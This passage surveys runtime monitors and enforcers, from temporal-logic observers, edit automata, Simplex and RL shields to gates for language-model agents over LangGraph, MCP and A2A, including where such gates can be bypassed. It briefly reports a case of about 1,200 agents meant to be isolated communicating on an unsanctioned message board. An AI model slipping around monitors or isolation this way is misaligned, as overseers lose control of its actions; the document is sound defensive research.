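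The observer cannot reach a verdict on any trace before tick 7, when the first window closes and the last one opens. The formula cannot be violated before the first window closes or satisfied before the last one opens.

Each obligation is a copy of one Lustre node for the operator "until", which requires a precondition to hold until an awaited event occurs inside its window. The node counts ticks and stores two bits, one for whether the precondition has held so far and one for whether the event has occurred in time. "Eventually" is an "until" without a precondition. The compiler treats "always p" as "not eventually not p", so it negates the node's input and swaps its outputs.

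Every node outputs two bits, one for "satisfied" and one for "violated", and both stay false until the verdict is known. Combining the obligations then takes only logic gates. An "and" is violated as soon as one part is violated, and satisfied once all parts are satisfied. An "or" is satisfied as soon as one part is satisfied, and violated once all parts are violated. These rules come from the logician Stephen Kleene.

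### Where the verdict comes later than it could

Combining verdicts in this way sometimes delays the result. Amjad and colleagues give the formula "eventually a, or eventually not a", which every trace satisfies, so LTL3 gives the verdict "satisfied" before anything has happened. At that point, each half on its own is still "not yet known". The formula "eventually b, or eventually not c" also starts with two undecided halves, and the whole formula is undecided as well. A rule that uses only the verdicts on the two halves therefore can't give the right verdict for both formulas.

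The Lustre observers have the same problem. For "eventually in [3,5] p, or eventually in [3,5] not p", Kleene's rule gives "not yet known" until tick 3, although the outcome is certain from the start. Kenwright and colleagues define the ideal verdict as LTL3 does, by looking at all continuations. However, they prove their compiler correct against a second definition, which goes through the windows tick by tick and combines the results. Combining the results can delay verdicts but does not make them wrong.

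A monitor that always gives its verdict as early as possible has to recognise when the remaining part of a formula has become trivially true or false. Amjad and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that rewriting the formula after each event achieves this if the program that simplifies it is powerful enough. Such a program can need a lot of computation. Designers can accept that, or use a simplifier that needs less and miss some early verdicts.

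One of the delays in the Lustre observers occurs simply because the node tests the previous value of the precondition. Kenwright and colleagues show a trace on which the precondition of an "until" with the window [2,4] becomes false at tick 2, before the awaited event has occurred. Nothing can satisfy the formula from that tick on, but the node reports the violation only at tick 3. A Moore machine would cause the same one-tick delay.

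### A rule with no end

A cruise control has no last tick, and its rules should apply for as long as it runs, so Kenwright and colleagues allow an unbounded "always" around a bounded formula. A literal implementation would start a new copy of the inner observer at every tick. Each copy reaches its verdict within the inner formula's horizon H, so at most H + 1 copies are needed at any moment.

The compiler keeps these copies in a shift register, a row of H + 1 slots. At each tick, a new copy enters at slot 0 and every other copy moves one slot along. When a copy reaches slot H, it has finished, and the observer reads its verdict. If that verdict is "violated", the whole rule is permanently violated. Otherwise the rule stays "not yet known", since no finite trace can confirm it. The request rule with a three-tick deadline would need four slots. The copy that starts with a request at tick 2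 reaches the last slot at tick 5, when the deadline expires.

The observer's memory is fixed and easy to calculate, because each obligation needs one bit per slot. One of the cruise-control rules has four obligations and a horizon of six ticks, which takes seven slots, so it needs 4 × 7 = 28 bits.

However, the register prevents early verdicts because the observer reads each copy only in the last slot. In the spring simulation, one deliberately strict rule requires two consecutive ticks within 0.02 of the target. For the copy that starts at tick 0, the pair has to be ticks 4 and 5, ticks 5 and 6, or ticks 6 and 7. The mass is still too far away at ticks 4, 5 and 6, which rules out all three pairs by tick 6, but the observer doesn't report the violation until tick 7. A one-tick delay hardly matters here, but if the rule required a hundred consecutive ticks instead of two, the alarm could come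 99 ticks after the violation was certain.

### What the evaluation supports

Kenwright and colleagues tested eight observers with 3 to 65 obligations each, four on the spring example and four on the car-following example. Compiled to C, the observers take between 6.7 and 206.5 nanoseconds per tick, depending mainly on the number of obligations. These measurements exclude input and output, so they don't include the time needed to obtain the values the observer reads. That omission is minor for a controller whose variables are already in memory.

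All four formulas with a bounded outer operator reached a verdict before their horizon. The largest, with 65 obligations, reached its verdict at tick 8 with a horizon of 23. All four verdicts were "satisfied", and an "eventually" can succeed at any point in its window but can fail only when the window closes. The results therefore show that satisfaction can be detected early, but they don't show the same for violations. The two violations in the evaluation came from unbounded rules, for which the register always waits until the horizon. In the car-following case, the violated rule required a ten-metre gap. The gap fell below ten metres at tick 11, and the alarm came at tick 14.

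The model checker Kind 2 gave the same result as the running observers on every property. This is limited evidence because both simulated plants take no outside input, so each has only one possible execution, and because Kind 2 checked the same observer code that had run. If the compiler had mistranslated a formula, both checks would have used the mistranslation.

As published, the "until" node would miss an event at tick 0, because its line for recording the awaited event begins `false -> ...`, which makes the record false at the first tick whatever the input. An observer for "always in [0,5] p" would therefore miss a failure at that tick. This could not show up in the tests, because none of the eight test formulas has a window that starts at tick 0. Comparing the observers with a separately written STL monitor on random traces would be a better test of the translation.

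Kenwright and colleagues stress size more than any other limitation. The number of obligations is the product of the window widths of all operators except the innermost, so it grows exponentially with nesting depth. The formula with 65 obligations has outer windows of 13 and 5 ticks. Two outer windows of 101 ticks each would produce 10,201. Many obligations overlap and could share memory, but the compiler doesn't yet implement this sharing.

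Neither plant contains a learned component or a real sensor. The position of the mass is an exact number inside the program, so the comparison that defines p is never wrong. The evaluation shows that nested deadlines take little computation to check once reliable streams exist, and Kenwright and colleagues name inputs from outside the program as the next step. The verdicts also apply only to the sampled values, so if the gap falls below six metres after one tick and recovers before the next, the stream does not record it.

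### When a verdict comes too late

In *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks*, Ulus (2019) objects to monitoring rules about the future. A controller needs the monitor's answer immediately, and an answer that arrives several ticks later "may be too late" to affect its decision. Tracking all possible futures also takes a lot of computation. Ulus therefore allows only operators that refer to the past, in Metric Temporal Logic, an older logic related to STL that works with yes-or-no facts.

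This restriction makes an efficient method possible. When an event occurs, the monitor marks the ticks for which it will count. Under the deletion rule, an approval at tick 1 marks ticks 1 to 4. A deletion at tick 3 therefore passes, and one at tick 6 fails. The monitor stores the marks as intervals, so an approval valid for three thousand ticks takes no more space than one valid for three.

Kenwright and colleagues reply that their observers delay the verdict only while the trace leaves it undecided. That is a fair answer for the bounded formulas, where an early p ends the wait, but it does not bring forward the alarm for a missed deadline. An answer to the request from tick 2 may still come until tick 5, so no monitor can correctly report a violation before then. Rewriting the rule in the past tense does not make the alarm any earlier, because "There must never be a request from three ticks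 ago with no answer since" also fails at tick 5.

A rule that requires a later event can delay the alarm, so the remedy is to require an earlier event instead. Under the rule "Every deletion must be followed by an approval within three ticks", the alarm may come three ticks after the files are gone. An observer can decide "Every deletion must come at most three ticks after an approval" in the same tick as the attempted deletion, when the software can still refuse it. Rules for actions that nobody can undo should therefore concern what has already happened. Deadlines are better suited to cases such as a missing report, which somebody can still write after the alarm.

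## How can a monitor prevent a violation instead of reporting it?

If a verdict comes in time, an enforcer can act on it to prevent the violation. Some enforcers can only stop the system. Others can drop or add individual actions, correct the system's inputs and outputs at each tick, or hand control to a second program.

### Stopping, suppressing and inserting

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that run beside a program and end it when its next step would break a rule. Schneider models them as security automata, state machines that read the program's steps one at a time. In one example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that accepts every step, and the first file read moves it to a second state that has no transition for a send. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor ends the program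 before the message leaves.

Like detection, this kind of enforcement works fully only for safety properties, and not even for all of them. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program does enforce it, although the person waiting still doesn't get to use the printer.

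*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats a monitor as a program that rewrites a stream of actions. A truncation automaton can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions while the program continues, and an insertion automaton can add actions. An edit automaton can do all three. For the agent that repairs servers, suppression would mean refusing an unapproved repair while the session continues. Insertion could add a missing checkpoint before the repair, but not a missing approval, which only a person can give. Ligatti and colleagues mention a similar limit for passwords and secret keys, which a monitor cannot make up. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) applies edit automata to industrial controllers that an attacker may have corrupted. The automata drop wrong commands and insert missing ones.

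Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcer to be sound and transparent. It is sound if its output always obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Without transparency, a monitor that blocked everything would count as an enforcer.

The extra powers add more when the monitor may delay actions. In a market example from Ligatti and colleagues, a customer who takes apples must pay for them, either before or afterwards. If the customer takes the apples first, the run so far breaks the rule, but a payment would repair it. A monitor in lockstep must pass on each action of a legal run before it looks at the next one. If it lets the apples go, the payment may never come, and if it blocks them, it may alter a run that a later payment would have made legal. Ligatti and colleagues prove that in lockstep all four kinds of automaton enforce exactly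 the safety properties, provided that the program may attempt its actions in any order and the monitor can control all of them. An edit automaton that may wait can enforce any property of finite runs. In the market example, it keeps the apples back until the payment arrives and then releases both.

Waiting is often impossible, though, because most interactive programs need the result of one action before they can choose the next. An agent, for example, may have to read a log file before it can decide what to repair. Ligatti and colleagues therefore consider lockstep the right standard for most interactive programs.

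### Correcting both sides of a tick

A pacemaker can neither stop nor wait. In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues therefore allow an enforcer only to change values, and it has to do so within the tick. At each tick their enforcer takes four steps:

1. It reads the input from the environment and replaces it if no output could make the tick legal.
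2. It runs the program on the resulting input.
3. It reads the program's output and replaces it if it would break the rule.
4. It releases the input and output together and updates its own state.

Write σ for the trace that reaches the enforcer, E(σ) for the trace it releases, and (x, y) for the input and output of the next tick. The formal requirements are:

```
soundness:      E(σ) satisfies the rule
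monotonicity:   if σ is a prefix of τ, then E(σ) is a prefix of E(τ)
instantaneity:  E(σ) has exactly as many ticks as σ
transparency:   if E(σ)·(x,y) satisfies the rule,
                then E(σ·(x,y)) = E(σ)·(x,y)
causality:      the enforcer settles the input before the program runs,
                and the output afterwards
```

Monotonicity means that the enforcer cannot take back anything it has released. Instantaneity means that it cannot delay, drop or add ticks. Transparency applies again after every correction, so an enforcer that has changed one tick must leave the next one unchanged if the trace released so far allows it.

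No enforcer can meet these requirements for every safety property. Suppose a machine must run in the tick after a start command and must stand still in the tick after a fault. If a start command and a fault fall in the same tick, nothing has gone wrong yet, but every output in the next tick breaks one of the two requirements. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that an enforcer exists exactly when the rule has no such dead ends:

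```
from every reachable state except the violation state,
    some pair (x, y) leads to a state that is not the violation state
```

If the condition holds, the enforcer always has a legal replacement available. If it fails, some legal trace leads to a dead end, and the enforcer must leave that trace unchanged until then to remain transparent. At the dead end, anything the enforcer releases violates soundness, and releasing nothing violates instantaneity.

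Engineers can often repair the rule by treating each dead end as a violation. For the machine, this means forbidding a start command in the same tick as a fault, so the enforcer removes the command while that can still prevent a violation. Removing one dead end may create another, so the algorithm repeats this step until no dead ends remain. The repair fails if the algorithm has to remove the starting state.

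The main case study is a pacemaker program connected to a simulated heart that deliberately produces flawed signals. One rule is that signals from the upper and lower chambers never arrive together, which the enforcer ensures by editing the program's input. Another forbids the pacemaker to stimulate both chambers at once, which the enforcer prevents by editing the output. On a small embedded processor, enforcement raised the mean running time from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds, or 12%. For some of the smaller test programs the increase was nearly 39%, because part of the added time is fixed. These figures show that the added running time is low enough to be practical, but they don't measure whether the simulated heart fared any better.

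### How late can a car still brake?

The six-metre rule for the cruise control passes the enforceability test because a gap of seven metres is always a legal next input. But if the sensor reports five metres, the enforcer can satisfy the rule by changing the reading to seven, which doesn't move the car any further from the one ahead. Pinisetty and colleagues edit inputs to deal with sensors that have failed or been attacked. To maintain a safe real gap, an enforcer has to apply the brakes early enough.

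Suppose a learned controller drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s². With speed v and braking b, stopping takes v²/(2b) = 400/16 = 25 metres. A monitor checks the gap every half second, during which the car covers another 10 metres. If the monitor finds a gap of 34 metres and lets the controller continue, the gap may be 24 metres at the next check, which is too short. With T for the time between checks, the rule for taking over is:

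```
brake if   gap < v·T + v²/(2b)        here 10 + 25 = 35 metres
```

Keeping six metres clear of the obstacle raises the limit from 35 to 41 metres. Both limits are for a controller that holds the speed constant until the next check. If it could accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the 35-metre limit would rise to almost 38 metres.

An alarm for the six-metre rule does not need this arithmetic, but it would not protect the car here. A car that starts braking six metres from the obstacle still hits it at about 17 m/s, and because the car covers ten metres between checks, it may hit the obstacle before the alarm goes off. A monitor can report a violation using only the rule and the relevant streams, but to prevent one it also needs a model of what the system can still recover from. Here, that model includes the brakes, the time between checks and the movement of the obstacle.

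An error in that model can make the monitor brake too late or when it doesn't need to. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 5 m/s², stopping takes 40 metres, and a car that starts braking at 35 metres hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. In the simulation by Kenwright and colleagues, the cars start 26 metres apart, so the 35-metre limit would make the follower brake at the first tick. But the car ahead is also moving. If it cannot brake harder than 8 m/s², it also needs 25 metres to stop, and the gap shrinks only by the ten metres the follower covers before reacting. A gap of 16 metres is then enough to satisfy the six-metre rule.

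### Switching to a controller that engineers can verify

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts as an unverified high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller that guarantees safety but performs less well, and a decision module that switches between them. The module switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller's actions may lead to danger, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. In the braking example, full braking is the fallback and the inequality is the switching rule.

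Simplex was originally a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The paper applies Simplex to deep learning and warns that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. A second copy of the learned controller would make a poor fallback because it would probably fail in the same situations. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components in general and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

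The fallback also determines how much freedom the learned controller has. For each fallback, engineers try to prove a region of attraction, a set of states from which the fallback returns the system to stable operation. If the proven region is much smaller than the true one, the decision module switches too early, as the 35-metre limit does behind a moving car. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by computing the region for the current situation and choosing among several fallbacks. The paper reports that the system stayed safe when faults were injected, and that it protected a controller trained by imitation, like the one that learned from recordings of human drivers.

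*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and proof because complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still infeasible. The pattern is also used beyond single control loops. In *GURU*, learned agents do the work, a rules engine is the decision module, and a validated solver or similar algorithm is the fallback.

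### Shields that remove only the dangerous choices

A Simplex fallback replaces the learned controller for a while, whereas a shield leaves it in charge and removes only its unsafe options. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Some of the errors are dangerous, so protection has to begin during training.

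They compute the shield in advance by solving a safety game on a simplified model of the environment. At each step the environment chooses an observation and the system then chooses an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The winning region W contains every state from which it can keep winning, whatever the environment does:

```
W is the largest set of safe states such that,
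    for every state g in W and every observation l,
        some action a leads from g, given l, to a state in W
```

A program can find W by starting with all the safe states and repeatedly removing those that fail the condition. This resembles the removal of dead ends for synchronous enforcers, except that an enforcer can replace an input, while in the game the system must handle whatever input the environment chooses. During operation, the shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in W.

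Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. A learner controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds and lets in up to two litres per second, while the outflow may be zero. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules and the model without being written into the rules, just as the 35 metres follow from the speed and the brakes.

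A shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after it and replace unsafe choices. A shield placed after the learner also works for a controller that has finished training. However, the learner may come to rely on the corrections, in which case the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible: a shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn it into a violation.

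The proof applies only to environments that the model covers. In the game, the system wins automatically as soon as the environment departs from the model, because no shield could prepare for arbitrary behaviour. Later work has mostly tried to weaken or replace the assumption of a known model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a small probability of violation, and its shield becomes almost the same as the original one when that probability is zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the environment's probabilities from data and allows for the uncertainty in them. Its shield guarantees safety with high confidence, while in its experiments, shields built on single best estimates could violate safety.

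*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes some of the manual work by generating the model from a simulated grid world. In one test, the agent has to cross ground beside lava, where it slips with probability 0.1, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit, such as 1% or 0.1%. This is convenient for research in simulators, where the program that runs the world contains its exact rules, but there is no such program for a road or a company's servers.

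### What if the blocked action was needed?

An enforcer can cause harm itself. A false intervention may brake a car hard with a lorry close behind it, whereas an observer's false alarm only takes up someone's attention. Correct interventions can be harmful too. When the pacemaker program tries to stimulate both chambers at once, the enforcer may replace the command with a pulse to either chamber or no pulse at all. The published algorithm picks a legal replacement at random, or looks up a random choice made in advance. If the heart needs a pulse at that moment, sending none obeys the rule but endangers the patient. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues also substitutes an arbitrary safe action, unless the learner ranks the actions by preference.

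Making the rule stricter does not help. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original, but it may forbid harmless runs, and the strictest rule forbids every run. In another of his examples, a seller who has received a payment may do nothing except deliver the service. The seller can obey this rule by shutting down without delivering it.

Part of the remedy is to write the needed action into the rules. Suppose an agent may restart a service only with approval. If it stops the service before approval arrives, the monitor blocks the restart and prolongs the outage. A second rule could require a stopped service to be running again within three ticks. Solving a safety game then shows that an agent that stops the service without approval may be unable to obey both rules, because the person who gives approval may not answer in time. The shield therefore blocks the stop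 until approval arrives. The enforceability test for synchronous enforcers would miss this problem if approval counted as an ordinary input, because the enforcer could then supply the approval itself.

The remedy covers only needs that someone has written down. For example, a monitor may refuse an unapproved deletion even though a hospital's database needs the disk space it would free. Engineers can handle some of these cases by choosing the replacement action themselves, such as moving the files to another disk. If they cannot identify a safe response for a given state, alerting someone who can decide quickly may do less harm than refusing the action automatically.

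## What must a monitor see and control in a language-model agent?

The pacemaker's enforcer sits between one program and one heart and acts once per tick. An agent that responds to computer incidents can do harm in several places. It may restart a service through a local function, send a report through a remote server and hand part of the job to another company's agent. No common clock drives these actions, so engineers have to decide what counts as a step, which events the monitor receives and where the software waits for the monitor's verdict. Ferrando designed AgenticRV to make these decisions explicit.

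### Steps instead of ticks

Physical time is a poor clock for rules about the order of an agent's actions, because the model may generate text for two minutes and then request three tools within a second. The steps used by LangGraph, a library for building agents, can be too coarse for such rules. As LangChain's *Graph API* explains, developers describe an agent as a graph. Each node is a function, such as one that calls the model, and the edges determine which node runs next. LangGraph executes the graph in "super-steps", and nodes that run in parallel share one. A single node can also run several operations. If a monitor took one step per super-step, a checkpoint and a remediation could fall into the same step, and the monitor could not determine which came first.

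Ferrando's temporal monitor instead counts held calls and successful completions, so a successful call takes two steps and a blocked or failed call takes one. The rule for the incident agent uses these units:

```
at every step:
    if the agent requests remediation,
        an approval came at most 6 steps ago
        and a checkpoint came at most 3 steps ago
    if the agent requests a report,
        the report contains no secret
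```

Approvals and checkpoints count from their completion, because a requested checkpoint may never come into existence. Remediations and reports count from the request, since the monitor can no longer prevent them afterwards. Suppose the agent collects diagnostics and saves a checkpoint after the approval:

| Step | Event | Age of approval | Age of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approval completes | 0 | – |
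| 1 | agent requests diagnostics | 1 | – |
| 2 | diagnostics complete | 2 | – |
| 3 | agent requests checkpoint | 3 | – |
| 4 | checkpoint completes | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | agent requests remediation | 5 | 1 |

The remediation passes with an approval that is five steps old. If the agent collects diagnostics twice before the checkpoint, the second call adds two steps, so the approval is seven steps old and the monitor rejects the remediation. Ferrando's safe and stale test cases have the same approval ages. The limits of six and three are test values, and a real deployment would need its own limits.

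### Watching an operation and holding it

AgenticRV attaches to an agent through adapters, which turn the activity of one kind of software into events. It has adapters for LangGraph and for two protocols. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. A server offers the tools, and client software around the model sends it requests. A simplified request looks like this:

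```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_records",
            "arguments": {"table": "old_logs"}}}
```

In one of Ferrando's integration tests, the adapter allowed a call to a harmless `echo` tool but blocked a call to `delete_records` before the server's function ran.

The other protocol is Agent2Agent (A2A), through which one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The client receives a card describing the agent, an identifier for the task and states such as "working" or "completed", but it has no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

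For some operations, an adapter can only emit an observation event, which reports the activity while it continues. At other points, called decision boundaries, it can emit a decision event and hold the operation until the monitors respond.

| Software | Operations the adapter can hold | Activity it can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | start of a graph, explicit state update, guarded tool | nodes, exposed routes, model calls, checkpoints, retries, errors |
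| MCP | tool call, reading a resource, opening handshake | results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | outgoing message, task request, cancellation request | status updates, finished work, failures |

With A2A, for example, a monitor can hold back a request for another company's agent to repair a server. Once the client sends the request, the monitor receives only status updates. The client can still try to cancel the task, but Ghumare notes that this returns an error if the task has already finished.

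An event's label does not show whether the adapter is holding the operation. If the developer configured the adapter only to observe, an MCP event marked "before" may describe a call that has already been sent. Calls that bypass the adapter produce no events. In Ferrando's example with a live model, the software contacts the model through an ordinary web client, so the adapter emits no model events. The missing events do no harm in that example because the rules concern only the tools.

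A new protocol version can also remove a boundary. Ferrando's adapter can hold MCP's opening handshake, but the version of MCP released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) has no handshake or sessions.

### From an event to a reaction

Each event in AgenticRV contains an identifier, its source, its kind, a timestamp and a set of data fields. A monitor receives only the kinds of events it subscribes to, and a projection selects the fields it may read. An abstraction turns those fields into the monitor's input, for example by mapping a completed approval to "approval = true". Either the projection or the abstraction can discard an event.

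Ferrando's main experiment uses two monitors with different inputs. The temporal monitor is Reelay, an existing tool that builds on Ulus's method for rules about the past. It receives the action's name and yes-or-no facts, but not the text of a report. The other monitor is ordinary Python code that receives only a report's destination and text. It checks the destination against a list of permitted hosts and searches the text for the string `INTERNAL_API_KEY=`, which stands in for a secret.

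The monitors also use different terms for their verdicts. Reelay might return "violation", and the Python monitor "unsafe_destination". AgenticRV translates both into "reject", one of four common verdicts alongside "permit", "inconclusive" and "error". A policy then combines the verdicts into a reaction. In the experiment, it blocks an operation if either monitor rejects it, and the adapter enforces the block by not calling the function or not forwarding the request. The policy uses only the common verdicts and shared settings such as priorities and deadlines, so developers can replace a monitor without changing the agent. The decisions stay the same as long as the new monitor produces the same common responses, including any timeouts.

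The adapters are reusable, but the abstraction depends on the application. For the incident agent, Ferrando wrote 57 lines of Python for the abstraction, a 15-line helper that classifies reports, and 76 lines that connect Reelay. The code is short, but someone still has to decide which event proves that a person has approved a repair, because AgenticRV does not derive this from a rule written in English.

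### What a monitor has to tell apart

Projection and abstraction can discard too much, and Ferrando gives an exact condition for when they do. Let H be the set of traces that can occur in a deployment, obs(τ) the input that the monitor receives from a trace τ, and b(τ) the correct answer after τ, such as "permit" or "reject":

```
An exact monitor exists if and only if,
    for all τ and τ′ in H:
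        if obs(τ) = obs(τ′), then b(τ) = b(τ′)
```

In other words, two traces that look alike to the monitor must have the same correct answer. The proof has two short parts:

- Suppose an exact monitor exists. Its answer depends only on its input, so it gives the same answer for two traces that look alike. The monitor is exact, so that answer is correct for both.
- Suppose traces that look alike always have the same correct answer. For each possible input, pick any trace that produces it and use that trace's correct answer. It doesn't matter which trace one picks, because all the candidates have the same answer. The resulting table is an exact monitor.

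The table may be infinite, so the result shows whether the information is sufficient but not how to build the monitor. If the information is insufficient, a monitor can still block every unsafe request by rejecting all ambiguous ones, but it may also reject some safe requests.

A projection can easily lose the identity of a task. Suppose a report on an incident needs an approval for that incident. The monitor should reject an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B. But if the projection drops the incident's identifier, this trace looks the same as one where the approval and the report both concern A, which the monitor should permit.

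MCP no longer has a session that could show which calls belong together. A server that needs to connect several calls returns a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls. A monitor that uses the handle therefore relies on the model to pass the right one. In Ferrando's test of this problem, the application, not the model, attaches the incident's identifier before the call.

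The facts also have to come from a trustworthy source, so Ferrando's application checks approvals itself. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but the protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A monitor for deletions therefore shouldn't rely on an annotation from an unknown server that marks a tool as read-only.

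### Blocked attempts and recoverable gates

Suppose the agent requests a remediation without approval and the software blocks it. The agent made an attempt, but nothing changed on the server. A monitor for the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved remediation" correctly reports a violation and keeps reporting it, because the request did happen. But if the software blocks every call while the monitor reports a violation, the agent can no longer do anything, including obtaining the approval.

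Ferrando's recoverable gate checks only whether the current request is permissible, given what has happened so far. The table shows four successive requests under the two arrangements, for an incident in which a person gives approval after the first request:

| Agent's request | Software that blocks while the alarm is latched | Recoverable gate |
|---|---|---|
| remediation without approval | blocks | blocks |
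| validation of the new approval | blocks | permits |
| checkpoint | blocks | permits |
| remediation | blocks | permits |

The Lustre observer for recent approvals has two variables that an enforcer can use: `bad`, which is true when the current deletion is a violation, and `alarm`, which stays true after the first violation. An enforcer that uses `bad` blocks the deletion but lets the agent continue. One that uses `alarm` stops the agent permanently, which is reasonable if the first violation should end the task.

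Resetting the latched monitor after every rejection would let the agent continue, but it could also erase a valid approval or the revocation of one. It is safer to run two monitors: a recoverable gate to make decisions and a latched monitor to keep the record.

The record should contain both attempts and effects. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime that keeps the model's proposals separate from the actions the host application authorises. Every attempted call should leave a permission decision in the trace, and every call that runs should also leave a start event and an end event. An investigator can then distinguish a deletion that the software blocked from one that failed while running.

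A response does not always mean that a call has completed. An MCP tool can respond with an error or with a request for further input, in which case the client sends the call again with a new request number. A monitor that treats every response as a success might record an approval that nobody gave. LangGraph can also repeat an effect, because when it resumes after an interruption, it reruns the affected node from the beginning. A report sent before the interruption may therefore go out twice, and the gate has to check both attempts to send it.

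### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando's other main result states when a gate that permits or blocks requests prevents every violation. Let L be the set of safe sequences of completed effects. L contains the empty sequence, and every beginning of a safe sequence is also safe. Write u for the effects completed so far and x for the one that the agent now requests. Every sequence of completed effects stays in L under four conditions:

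1. Every effect passes through a decision boundary.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate judges x against the actual u.
3. A mandatory gate answers before release and rejects every x for which ux is not in L.
4. A rejection, or a failure to reach a verdict, really blocks the effect.

The proof is by induction over the completed effects. At the start, u is empty and therefore in L. If the software blocks x, u does not change. If it releases x, the gate cannot have rejected it, so ux is in L.

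The first condition fails if any route bypasses the monitor, such as a tool that the developer forgot to wrap. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, describes such a route. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

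Concurrent calls can break the second condition even if each check is correct by itself. In Agentao's published procedure, for example, the runtime decides on all the calls in one model response before it runs any of them, so its decision on the second call cannot take into account the effect of the first.

The third condition requires a correct rule, enough information to apply it, and a gate that the agent cannot bypass. MCP itself doesn't guarantee such a gate. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but an application can comply with the protocol without offering that option.

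For the fourth condition, developers have to decide what happens if a monitor crashes or misses its deadline. A fail-open system releases the operation, and a fail-closed system blocks it. AgenticRV supports both, but the proof requires failing closed. If AgenticRV detects that events are missing, it marks the monitor as out of step, because its stored history may be wrong. Failing closed can block a repair if the monitor crashes during an outage.

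Jin and colleagues also want ambiguous cases to fail closed, and Agentao denies malformed calls and unknown tools. However, its published decision procedure permits a call to a known tool when no rule matches and the tool does not require confirmation. A missing rule can therefore let a dangerous call through. Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee for Agentao.

Ferrando's result covers only decisions to permit or block. If the adapter replaces a dangerous call with another one, the monitor must check the replacement too. Rules about elapsed time need further care because blocking a call can break them. For example, if a stopped service must be restarted within a time limit, blocking the restart can break that rule.

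### Tests with scripted requests

Ferrando's main experiment tests whether the two monitors work together. A driver program runs seven scripted action sequences through a real LangGraph workflow, without a language model. The tools write their effects to a ledger in memory, which shows what the software released. Ferrando designed 6 of the sequences' 34 requests to be unsafe and the other 28 to be safe.

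| Monitors switched on | Unsafe requests that ran | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Reelay alone | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| the report monitor alone | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Reelay and the report monitor | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

On its own, Reelay missed a report sent to a forbidden destination and a secret report that the application had wrongly classified as harmless. The report monitor caught both, but it missed a remediation without approval and one with a stale approval, because it receives no information about approvals. Safe requests still went through after a rejection, as they should with a recoverable gate.

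The result shows that the monitors complement each other on cases built to need both. It doesn't show how often they would keep an agent safe, because Ferrando chose the unsafe requests and the rules together. An agent that chose its own actions might do something harmful that neither rule covers. The result also doesn't measure detection rates on benchmark tasks.

A second experiment tests the condition on what a monitor must tell apart. Approvals happen in LangGraph, and reports go through an MCP server. Each report needs an approval for its own incident. Seven scripted sequences contain eight report requests, six unsafe and two safe. Both monitors are active throughout, and the experiment varies only the information that reaches the temporal monitor.

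| Information for the temporal monitor | Unsafe reports released (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| events from LangGraph and MCP, with incident identifiers | 0 | 0 |
| the same events without identifiers | 1 | 0 |
| events from MCP only, with identifiers | 0 | 2 |

Without identifiers, the monitor accepted an approval for incident A as permission to report on incident B. With only the MCP events, it had no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports. The rule's logic was the same in both cases, so the missing information caused the errors.

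Ferrando also compared Reelay's verdicts with those of a separately written program. The two agreed at all 5,910 steps of the 1,554 possible sequences of up to four events, drawn from six kinds. These sequences are too short to reach the six-step limit on approvals, so Ferrando tested 35 more cases, varying the ages of the approval and checkpoint around their limits. Reelay permitted the remediation exactly when both were recent enough. These tests are stronger evidence for the monitor than a check that reuses its code, but they cover only one rule and short histories.

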